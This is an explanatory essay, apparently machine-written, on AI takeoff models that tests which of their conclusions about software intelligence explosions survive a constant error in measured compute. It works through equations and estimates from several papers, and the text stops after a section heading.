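# Which conclusions of AI takeoff models survive a constant error in measured compute

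## How compute enters takeoff models, and how to test for a constant error

AI takeoff models are mathematical models of how fast AI would improve once AI systems do much of the AI research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now describe that feedback loop with equations, mostly borrowed from growth economics, and fit them to data on AI progress so far. They use some models to answer the yes-or-no question of whether progress would keep accelerating without further growth in hardware, and others to estimate a speed, a ceiling or a date.

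Nearly all AI takeoff models take compute as an input. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that computer chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI companies seldom publish how much they use, so modelers rely on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of three or ten. If every figure in a series is three times too high, the ratios and growth rates in the series are still correct. A constant error therefore doesn't affect conclusions that rest on ratios, but it does undermine those that compare compute with an absolute quantity.

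Here, an error is constant if measured compute equals true compute times the same number k at every date, for every firm and in every use.

### Three uses of compute, and what outsiders know of them

AI companies use compute in three ways that matter here. Training compute is used for the run that produces an AI model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that show researchers which ideas work. Inference compute is used to run finished AI models. The portion of it that matters for takeoff models is the portion that runs AI systems as researchers, because it limits how many of them can work at once. The word "compute" on its own means different things in different papers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for inference compute alone, while Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, are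 mainly interested in experimental compute.

Outsiders have to estimate all three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) lists the quantities that takeoff models need and the data available for each. It reports "scarce data on model training compute since 2024" and, for the inference compute that companies use for research, "No data available".

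Outsiders' knowledge of experimental compute comes from a few companies' accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The MiniMax and Z.ai totals come from stock-market filings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated OpenAI's total, about $5 billion for 2024, from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September, using projections for the last quarter. These figures measure spending rather than operations, and Denain and Wu point out that a dollar spent on experiments buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle more between experiments. An Epoch AI analyst studying how much compute each of the five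 best-supplied developers uses had no "great estimate" for any of them, and inferred OpenAI's from the electrical capacity of its data centers.

The methods for estimating the compute used to train a single model are better, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, describes them. One method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Training OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, for example, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, that makes 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Another method counts the operations that the model's architecture requires, which for a language model is about six per parameter for each unit of training text. When a developer has released too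 little information for either method, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. Such figures are of little use to takeoff modelers, because inferring compute from scores requires assuming how efficient the model's software is.

Epoch AI's 90% ranges for these estimates extend a factor of three either way for those it calls confident, ten for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, such as its estimate for GPT-4. Developers know their own compute much more precisely. In guidelines summarized in WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission asks them for figures accurate to within 30%.

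Some of the outsiders' error is exactly the same for every model. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, so someone who counts it as one gets half as much compute for every model in the database. Errors in utilization are nearly the same across models. When Denain and Wu simulated the uncertainty in their figures, they applied each sampled value of utilization to all the models, reasoning that utilization depends more on the market and the period than on the model. But a wrong guess about how long one secret cluster ran affects only one model. A constant error is therefore an idealization that fits part of the real error well and part of it badly, but it is useful because its effects can be worked out exactly.

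### The research equation

Most takeoff models describe progress in AI software with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the constants in plain words. δ is productivity per researcher. λ, which is at most one, allows for researchers stepping on one another's toes: with λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once get only twice as much done. β, which is above zero, stands for the fishing-out of ideas, where the easy ones go first and each later improvement takes more effort. (Whitfill and Wu write φ for the whole exponent 1−β.)

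The exponents are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. So λ = 0.5 also means that 1% more research effort raises the speed of progress by about half a percent. Elasticities have no units, but δ does, because it converts whatever R counts, people or FLOP, into progress per year. A constant error in compute therefore usually changes the value of δ.

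"Software level" here means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose by the same factor. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with twice the chips and twice the efficiency can do what previously took four times the chips.

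Since these quantities multiply, their growth is easiest to follow in log points, which are 100 times the change in the natural logarithm. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or 161 log points. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration, it adds another 110, and effective compute grows by 271 log points a year, or fifteenfold. If all the compute figures are three times too high, each year's logarithm is 110 points too high, so the difference from one year to the next is still 161.

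### Putting labor and compute together

Research effort takes both labor, whether human or artificial, and compute for experiments. The usual way of combining them is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function:

R = [γ C^ρ + (1−γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

C is compute, L is labor, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above one, compute and labor are substitutes, so a company short of chips can make up much of the loss by choosing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below one, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for compute. When σ is exactly one, the function takes the simpler Cobb-Douglas form, R = C^γ L^(1−γ).

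γ is the share parameter, the weight on compute. It is easy to confuse with the fraction of research spending that goes to compute. For a company that minimizes its costs the two coincide when σ is one. Otherwise the value of γ depends on the units in which one counts C and L, and spending fractions do not.

Whitfill and Wu derive from these two equations the conditions under which software would improve explosively with hardware fixed, once AI systems can replace human researchers. If labor and compute are substitutes, λ must exceed β. In the Cobb-Douglas case, (1−γ)λ must exceed β. If they are complements, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. No quantity of compute appears in these conditions, but the values of λ, β, σ and γ come from data that include compute, so one still has to check whether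 an error in compute changes them.

### The test

The test has three steps:

1. Replace C by kC everywhere that compute appears in the model, including in ratios and prices.
2. Refit the free constants to the same observations of progress.
3. See which outputs change.

Most of the work happens at the refitting. Nobody looks up δ in a table. A modeler picks the δ with which the equation reproduces the progress of past years, and a modeler with inflated compute figures would have picked a smaller one. (The calculations that follow are original and do not come from the papers named alongside them.)

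Take the simplest case, in which research effort is nothing but compute, R = C. The modeler sees kC and fits some constant δ′, so the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ′ (kC)^λ A^(1−β)

This matches the history if δ′ = δ/k^λ. The factor k^λ then cancels, leaving the original equation for both past and future dates, so the path of A is the same.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that software improves by 110 log points a year when compute is 100 units and A is 1. Then δ is 1.10/√100, or 0.110. A modeler who believes that compute is 300 units calculates δ as 1.10/√300, or 0.0635. If compute quadruples while A is still near 1, the modeler with true figures forecasts growth of 0.110 × √400 = 2.20, or 220 log points a year. The modeler with inflated figures forecasts the same growth, since 0.0635 × √1200 = 2.20. Someone who used the inflated figures but kept δ at 0.110 would notice the error, because they would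 get 191 log points for the present year against an observed 110.

Compute also enters the measurement of A. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to observe directly, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the convention of dividing a capability index by training compute and calling the quotient A. If measured training compute is k times too high, A comes out k times too low. Replacing A with A/k in the research equation keeps the equation's form but adds another power of k to the constant, which becomes δ/k^(λ+β). The growth rate of A doesn't change. Tadepalli makes the general point that the technology level has "no natural units", so its scale is a matter of choice.

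With labor in the picture, the share parameter has to move as well. Writing kC for C in the CES function and refitting gives a new weight γ′ that satisfies

γ′/(1−γ′) = k^(−ρ) γ/(1−γ)

and a leftover constant that goes into δ. σ does not change. Suppose that σ is 0.5, γ is 0.5 and compute is three times too high. The new γ is 0.75. A reader of the two fitted models might think that their authors disagree about how much compute matters, yet in both of them 1% more compute raises research effort by the same percentage at every date. The higher weight exactly offsets the inflated figures. In the Cobb-Douglas case γ itself stays put, so the condition (1−γ)λ > β comes through untouched. The danger lies in a modeler who fixes γ at some round number beforehand. That rules out the adjustment, and k gets into the results.

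### The same test in a regression

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu look at how companies divide their money. If a company chooses compute and labor so as to minimize its costs, the CES function implies that

ln(C/L) = σ ln(w/p) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ))

where w is the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. One can then regress the logarithm of compute per researcher on the logarithm of the price ratio. σ is the slope, the extent to which companies shift toward compute as it gets cheaper relative to people. Multiply every compute figure by k and the left side rises by ln k in every observation. The intercept takes up the ln k, and the slope stays the same. If compute per researcher grew eightfold while the price ratio grew fourfold, the slope is ln 8/ln 4, or 1.5. Triple the compute figures at both dates and the growth is still eightfold.

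The error also affects the price p, which is in dollars per FLOP. Someone who overcounts the operations in an hour of chip time by a factor of k makes C k times too high and p k times too low. Both variables then shift by ln k, so the intercept changes by (1−σ) ln k and the slope is still correct.

In this regression, k can differ between firms. Whitfill and Wu give each firm its own intercept, so each firm's k only has to stay constant over the years. Their headcounts include people who do no research and their salary figures leave out part of the pay, but they note that neither does harm if the proportions stay constant over time. Their figure for research compute depends more heavily on this argument. They set it at one third of training compute for every firm and every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. One third may well be wrong, but that doesn't matter if the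 true ratio has stayed constant. They warn that both of their estimates could be wrong if it has changed a lot.

### When a constant error stops being harmless

A constant error is harmless as long as the same k applies at every date and everywhere compute appears, and the model uses no absolute figure from a source that does not share the error.

Outside levels usually enter through the number of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu write this number as AC/c, where C is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. If c is measured on the same chips as C, both contain the factor k, and it cancels. It doesn't cancel if c comes from an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based their early forecasts of human-level AI on this kind of estimate. Suppose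 a company appears to have 10^20 operations per second for running AI researchers and each one needs 10^15, which gives 100,000 researchers. If the company's measured compute is three times the true figure, the true number of researchers is about 33,000, and with λ = 0.5 the model overestimates the initial rate of software improvement by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

Even here something survives. Ord puts AI labor, C times A, in the place of research effort, which turns the research equation into

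dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, growth accelerates if λ exceeds β and slows down otherwise, regardless of the size of C. The same error can therefore make a forecast of the initial growth rate wrong without changing the forecast of whether growth accelerates.

The conditions can fail in five ways:

- The error drifts, as it may when chips move to shorter number formats whose operations count the same in FLOP, and a modeler then mistakes part of the error for growth.
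- The error follows prices, so that a regression on the price of compute yields a slope that mixes the error with the firms' real behavior.
- Different uses of compute carry different errors, and the ratio of, say, experiments to training is wrong even though each series is off by a constant factor.
- Elasticities vary with scale, in which case a wrong figure for compute puts the model at the wrong point on its own curve.
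- An outside level enters, and k no longer cancels from the comparison.

An error that differs between uses of compute can cause the error in the total to change over time. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Suppose such a share rose from 0.2% to 20%, and outsiders overestimated this inference by a factor of three but measured everything else correctly. The value of k for the total would rise from 1.004 to 1.4 in six months, even though the error in each use stayed constant.

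### A relative from biology

Biologists who fit equations to data have a formal version of this test. *Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method* (Castro and de Boer, 2020) describes a way to check whether any amount of clean data could determine a model's parameters. The method multiplies each parameter and each unobserved variable by an unknown factor, then looks for combinations of factors that leave the equations unchanged. A parameter is identifiable only if its factor must equal one.

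Their first example is a population that dies off at a rate ab, so that dx/dt = −abx. Doubling a and halving b leaves the population's path unchanged, so observing the population can determine the product ab but not a or b separately. If immigrants also arrive at a constant rate a, and the death rate is b alone, then dx/dt = a − bx. Rescaling a or b now changes the data, so one can recover both.

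In the research equation with R = C, progress stays the same if C is multiplied by some factor and δ is divided by that factor to the power λ. Data on progress therefore reveal δC^λ but not δ and the level of C separately. Castro and de Boer see this as a problem because it limits what an experimenter can learn, but it helps a forecaster with bad compute figures, because the forecast does not need a level that the data cannot reveal. This no longer holds when the model includes a level fixed independently of C. Total research labor in Whitfill and Wu's model is the human headcount plus AC/c, so once the headcount and c are fixed, rescaling C changes the total. Castro and de Boer also note the connection to dimensional analysis in physics, where a law cannot depend on the choice of units. A constant error in measured compute is equivalent to a change of units.

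Villaverde and Massonis (2021), in *On testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, showed that the method detects only changes of scale. In a standard model of a firing neuron, adding a constant to a hidden variable and adjusting two parameters by addition to match leaves the output unchanged, yet the method classifies every parameter as identifiable. In their reply, *The limitations, dangers, and benefits of simple methods for testing identifiability*, Castro and de Boer (2021) agreed that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for identifiability, and defended the test as something a biologist with little mathematics can do in a few minutes with pen and paper.

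The three-step test for compute is similarly narrow. It clears only errors that multiply true compute by a constant, so it does not clear an omission of fixed size. Suppose that outsiders miss 10^24 FLOP of unreleased work every year. When a company's true total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, they see half of it, and k is 0.5. When the total reaches 10^26 FLOP, they see 99% of it, and k is 0.99. Because k has drifted, measured compute has grown 99-fold while true compute has grown 50-fold.

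## Returns to software research in the Eth, Davidson and Houlden models

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI systems do all the AI research, better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Davidson and Houlden then estimated the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

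The simulations start when a company deploys AI that can replace all its human researchers, and compute stays fixed from then on. AI labor is compute times software level, so it grows at the same rate as software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then work on the next doubling. That doubling is harder than the last because ideas get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on whether the larger workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty.

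Dividing Ord's version of the research equation by A gives the growth rate of software:

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed one. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7%, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 7% more time than the one before.

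*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets AI labor equal to a constant times A. A constant error in measured compute changes that constant and therefore the speed of progress, but it does not change the condition for acceleration, λ > β.

Forethought's model also includes experiments, which need both compute and labor, and combines these two inputs in the Cobb-Douglas form. Its r is therefore (1−γ)λ/β, where γ is the weight on compute, with a median of 0.5. The level of experimental compute still cancels because the model's remaining constants are fitted to growth rates at the start of the simulation, which is the refitting step of the test for a constant error.

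### r as a ratio of growth rates

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but a period of steady progress reveals their ratio. Before automation, the growth rate of software is

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If software has improved at a steady rate, the right-hand side has stayed constant, and so has its logarithm, ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A. The rate of change of that logarithm is therefore zero:

λ g_R − β g_A = 0, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

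Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive the same ratio and call dividing the growth rates the naive method.

The error k cancels in this ratio. If software grew by 110 log points a year and research effort by 88, r is 1.25, even if every figure for R is three times too high. When R combines several inputs, Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth as the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. A constant error doesn't change the growth rates, or the shares, which are calculated from dollars.

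A ratio of growth rates also does not depend on the unit of time, unlike some rougher proxies for r. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient in a year while research effort doubles. Dividing three by two gives a proxy of 1.5. At the same growth rates, this method gives 2.25 over two years (nine divided by four) and 1.22 over six months. The ratio of the logarithms is ln 3/ln 2, or 1.58, for any period. A constant error in measured compute changes none of these numbers, so a proxy can be unaffected by that error and still be wrong.

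If A and R both grow exponentially, their history can be used to estimate r but not the separate exponents, since exponents of 1 and 0.8 fit exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.4. Real data are often nearly as uninformative. In figures for US productivity and research from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between input and output. They calculated that, with this correlation, 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three would. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity. This uncertainty affects any forecast of speed, because speed depends on λ itself.

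### Published estimates

The 2024 estimates have been superseded, though later ones build on them. Erdil and colleagues had their best software data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. For the input, they used the volume of experiments completed each day on Stockfish's shared testing platform, measured in test games. For the output, they converted the engine's playing strength into efficiency. Their fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut of dividing efficiency growth (55% a year) by test growth (23% a year) gives 2.4, which is above one, while the fitted r is below one. The shortcut is unreliable here because growth was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks, and because λ is small.

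For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, so they started from broad prior guesses about the constants and updated them on that one figure. They estimated returns of 1.44 for computer vision between 2012 and 2022 (90% range 0.82 to 2.42) and 1.58 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error (0.46 to 3.67). The constant error k cancels from these estimates as well, because they measured inputs and outputs relative to their starting values. With raw units, a prior guess about δ would have been a guess about absolute quantities, and the error could have affected the results.

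Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for language, vision and reinforcement learning. Language had the highest estimate, and only its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1. The other two intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

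Counting papers misses a great deal of research. This would not affect the estimate of r if the missing research had grown at the same rate as published research, since the undercount would then be a constant factor. Ho and Whitfill doubted that papers were a good proxy, so they also tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's compute spending grew by 130 log points a year and its staff by 85, and they gave compute a weight of 0.67. With software growing by 110 log points a year, r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. They think academic research grew more slowly, in which case including it would raise r.

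The OpenAI figures also show that an error in measured compute that drifts over time changes r. Ho and Whitfill measured compute in dollars. If a dollar bought 35% more arithmetic each year, compute grew by 160 log points rather than 130, and r falls from 0.96 to 0.81. Getting the price of a chip wrong by the same factor every year would not have changed r.

Forethought's own estimate starts from 1.4, a figure for computer vision that comes from the same line of work at Epoch AI, and then changes it five times:

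- It doubles to 2.8, because more efficient training produces more capable AI researchers as well as more of them.
- It rises to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.
- It falls to 3, because compute for experiments no longer grows.
- It falls to 1.7, because researchers with fixed hardware cannot look for easy gains at larger scales.
- It falls to 1.2, because by 2030 researchers will have used up some of the easier ideas.

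The median is therefore 1.2, and Forethought uses a range that extends a factor of three in each direction, from 0.4 to 3.6. It spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which gives a 58% chance that r is above one. That agrees with its statement that software progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after automation, at least at first.

This median depends more on the adjustments than on the vision data. The factor of two for capability, for example, is a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. For gains in efficiency alone, Forethought puts r between one and two, and Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07.

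Nearly all the adjustments are ratios, so a constant error in compute does not change them. The exception is the last one, in which Forethought assumes that r falls evenly to zero as software approaches its limits, about ten orders of magnitude away. That distance depends on absolute quantities of compute, but the effect of an error is small. If true training compute were three times larger than measured, the distance would grow by half an order of magnitude, and the median r would rise from 1.19 to 1.21.

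Newer data would help more than further adjustments. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They noted that those estimates come from years when compute grew quickly, which could have made software research look more productive than it was. Ho and Whitfill doubt the equation as much as the data. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years.

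### The initial speed-up

r determines whether progress accelerates after automation. How fast it is going at the start depends on how much more labor the AI systems supply than the humans they replace. If labor is the only input to research, the initial speed-up is

speed-up = (AI labor / human labor)^λ

AI labor is AC/c, where c is the compute needed per AI researcher. If the value of c comes from a source other than the measured compute data, then measuring compute wrong by a constant factor k makes the speed-up wrong by a factor of k^λ.

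Forethought does not calculate AI labor from compute. It stipulates that AI systems will replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable ones, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labor. It then estimates what that increase would do for software:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers with a geometric mean of five for overall progress, which makes ten for software if software accounts for half of progress.
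- The same researchers gave higher figures when asked about each source of speed-up separately, and these make 28 for software.
- Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, thought that ten times less compute would slow them by 40%, which led its authors to a speed-up of 21.
- A calculation with the research equation gives 15.

The last of these shows how much the extra labor speeds up progress. With λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone else's work. Together they multiply it by 15. Forethought settled on a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

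These estimates don't use measured compute. The researchers answered questions about ratios, and the calculation assumes a 900-fold increase in research labor. A constant error could still make that assumption unrealistic, because a company needs enough chips to run that many AI researchers. If its true compute is three times the measured figure, it can reach the 900-fold increase with less efficient software than Forethought would expect, or it will have more than 900 times the labor when its AI can first do all the research.

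Chan and colleagues do calculate a workforce from compute, so their result depends on an outside estimate of the level of compute. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day, which gives a workforce of 20 million researchers. The benchmark figure doesn't depend on OpenAI's number of chips, so if outsiders underestimate OpenAI's compute by a factor of three, they underestimate the workforce by the same factor. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way in the number of tokens per researcher-day, so the outside estimate of compute is probably the less certain half of the calculation.

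With Forethought's exponent of 0.3 for extra researchers, a threefold error in the workforce becomes a 1.39-fold error in the speed-up. The error may be even smaller. Ho and Whitfill point out that the research equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which research effort cannot do much without better software to build on. If research is limited in this way, extra AI labor adds little, and miscounting it has little effect on the speed-up.

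### Time to runaway growth

When r exceeds one, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the equations software reaches infinity on a particular date. Set A to 1 at the moment of automation, and let g be the growth rate of software just afterwards. Then

dA/dt = g A^(1+λ−β)

Ord finds the time to reach a given level by dividing each small gain in A by the speed at that point and adding up the results. For all levels from one to infinity, the sum is

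T = ∫₁^∞ dA / (g A^(1+λ−β)) = 1/((λ−β)g)

The sum is finite only if λ exceeds β, so the condition for runaway growth has no compute term. The date depends on g, which in turn depends on the initial speed-up.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0.4, software grew by 110 log points a year before automation, and measured compute implies 100 times as much AI labor as the human labor it replaces. The speed-up is √100, or 10, and g is 11 a year. The first doubling takes 22 days, each later one takes 93% as long as the one before, and together they take 0.91 years. Now suppose that true compute is three times larger and that the compute needed per researcher is an outside level:

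| | Measured compute | True compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI labor relative to human labor | 100 | 300 |
| Initial speed-up | 10 | 17.3 |
| Software growth just after automation, per year | 11 | 19.1 |
| Returns to research, r | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Time to runaway growth | 0.91 years | 0.52 years |

The time to reach every earlier milestone changes by the same factor of √3. Software becomes a thousand times better after 5.4 months with measured compute and after 3.1 months with true compute. If the compute needed per researcher had the same error, AI labor would be 100 times human labor in both cases and none of the dates would change.

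An error in λ can change the results more than an error in the level of compute. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is still 1.25, and a history of steady growth would look the same in both cases. But the initial speed-up is 100 instead of 10, and runaway growth takes 17 days.

Chan and colleagues start from the present pace of software progress, a doubling every 4.5 months, with no initial speed-up. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages over Ho and Whitfill's three fields. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. The calculation does not use the level of compute, so a constant error in measured compute leaves the 17 months unchanged. The value of λ is again the weak point, because a value above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic.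 With r unchanged, the 17 months become about 23 if λ is 1 and about 44 if λ is 0.5.

Ord shows that software could not approach infinite quality by a fixed date unless the time to build each new generation of AI shrank toward zero. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. At most three such runs fit into the 0.91 years that the example takes to reach runaway growth. In a variant from Forethought, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The pace then doubles after every N+1 doublings of software instead of every N. In the example N is 10, and the change lengthens the time to runaway growth to exactly one year. With three times the compute, it is 0.58 years.

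### Distance to the limits of software

In Forethought's model, the explosion ends because software efficiency, A, has a ceiling. Each doubling of A lowers r, the returns to software research, by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

Forethought estimates this distance from two figures. It puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP and, in what it calls a toy calculation, assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP. If that AI researcher performs as well as a human expert using the same compute to run, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought widens this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

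Forethought then estimated how far human learning is from the best possible. The largest gain could come from more data. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of information in 30 years, at one per second, whereas developers get the best results from language models with about 20 pieces of training text per parameter. On that comparison, a brain with far more experience could be 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints another 3 to 100. Multiplied together with several smaller factors, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought cut the upper end to 10, partly because some gains might have been counted twice, and arrived at a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

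The figure of 10^24 FLOP for human learning comes from estimates of the brain, so an error in measured AI compute does not affect it. If training the first automated researcher took three times as much compute as the measured 10^28, the gap between AI and human learning would be 4.5 orders of magnitude instead of 4. At Forethought's rate of tenfold growth in effective compute each year, that would add about half a year to the range of 6 to 16 years of progress. The point where progress starts to slow would move from 1.8 orders of magnitude after automation to 1.9.

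Half an order of magnitude is small compared with the guesswork in the rest of the estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the ceiling 100,000 times above the software of GPT-6, which was still a future model at the time. That is five orders of magnitude, less than the bottom of Forethought's range, although the two estimates may have different starting points.

### The headline forecasts

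For each run of the simulation, Forethought drew random values for r, the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling and the returns to parallel labor from their ranges. At least three years of AI progress took place within one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years of progress did in about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate. Forethought assumes that compute and software contributed equally to that rate, so with compute fixed in the simulation, three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress.

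A constant error, k, in measured compute affects the 60% chance that progress accelerates differently from the 60% chance of three years' progress in one year. The chance of acceleration depends on r, the returns to software research, and k cancels out of r except in the minor adjustment for approaching limits. The chance of three years' progress in one year depends heavily on the initial speed-up. Forethought notes that doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast.

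A simplified calculation, which is not Forethought's, gives a rough size for the effect. If r stays at one, progress neither speeds up nor slows down after automation. Fitting three years of progress into one year then requires an initial speed-up of at least 6, and fitting in ten years requires at least 20. Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, spread evenly over the logarithm, gives a 60% chance of the first and a 17% chance of the second, close to the results of the full simulation. If true compute supplies three times as much AI labor, every speed-up is 1.39 times larger, and the chances rise to 72% and 29%.

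Changing the model's design can have about that much effect at most. In another variant, Forethought lets AI speed up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, and starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling because the simulation begins earlier. The chance of three years' progress in one year is 59%, almost the same as before, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%.

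## Efficiency and capability as separate conditions in Tadepalli's model

Forethought's simulations begin when AI can do all of AI research. Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, covers the time before that, when AI can do some research tasks and people must do the rest. In this model, progress can accelerate without end even if people always have to do some of the tasks.

The model departs from the usual research equation because that equation adds all research effort into one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that if the equation is taken literally, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

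### Tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, α. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can do. Multiplying efficiency by the inference compute that runs AI researchers gives the supply of AI labor, X, which Tadepalli calls effective compute and measures in researcher-equivalents. When X is 300, the company's chips do as much work on automated tasks as 300 people could.

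If a new model writes better code than the old one at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the gain as efficiency, though most people would call the new model more capable. Capability in Tadepalli's sense rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that previously only people could do.

Both quantities depend on the software level A:

X = q C A^η and 1 − α = A^(−μ)

C is inference compute, and q converts it into researchers. When A rises by 1%, the same chips do η% more work, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Research needs all the tasks, so they are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. If the company assigns its L researchers and its chips as well as possible, research effort is

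R = [α^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Once AI can do so many tasks that people have to go back and help with the automated ones, R equals L + X.

Progress in efficiency can't replace progress in capability, or the reverse, because R has two limits. One is that R cannot exceed L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much compute a company has, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, 100 researchers whose AI can do 60% of tasks produce at most as much as 1,050 researchers without AI. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 37,000. Greater efficiency brings the company closer to this limit but doesn't raise it.

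R also cannot exceed L + X, the total labor available. Automating more tasks spreads the same chips over more work without adding labor. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in ordinary growth models, where a fixed population cannot sustain exponential growth because ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed one:

efficiency returns = λη/β

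capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

In the long run, the lower of the efficiency returns and the capability returns determines whether progress speeds up. If efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45, raising capability returns to 10 does not change the long-run acceleration.

### Recovering the returns from growth rates

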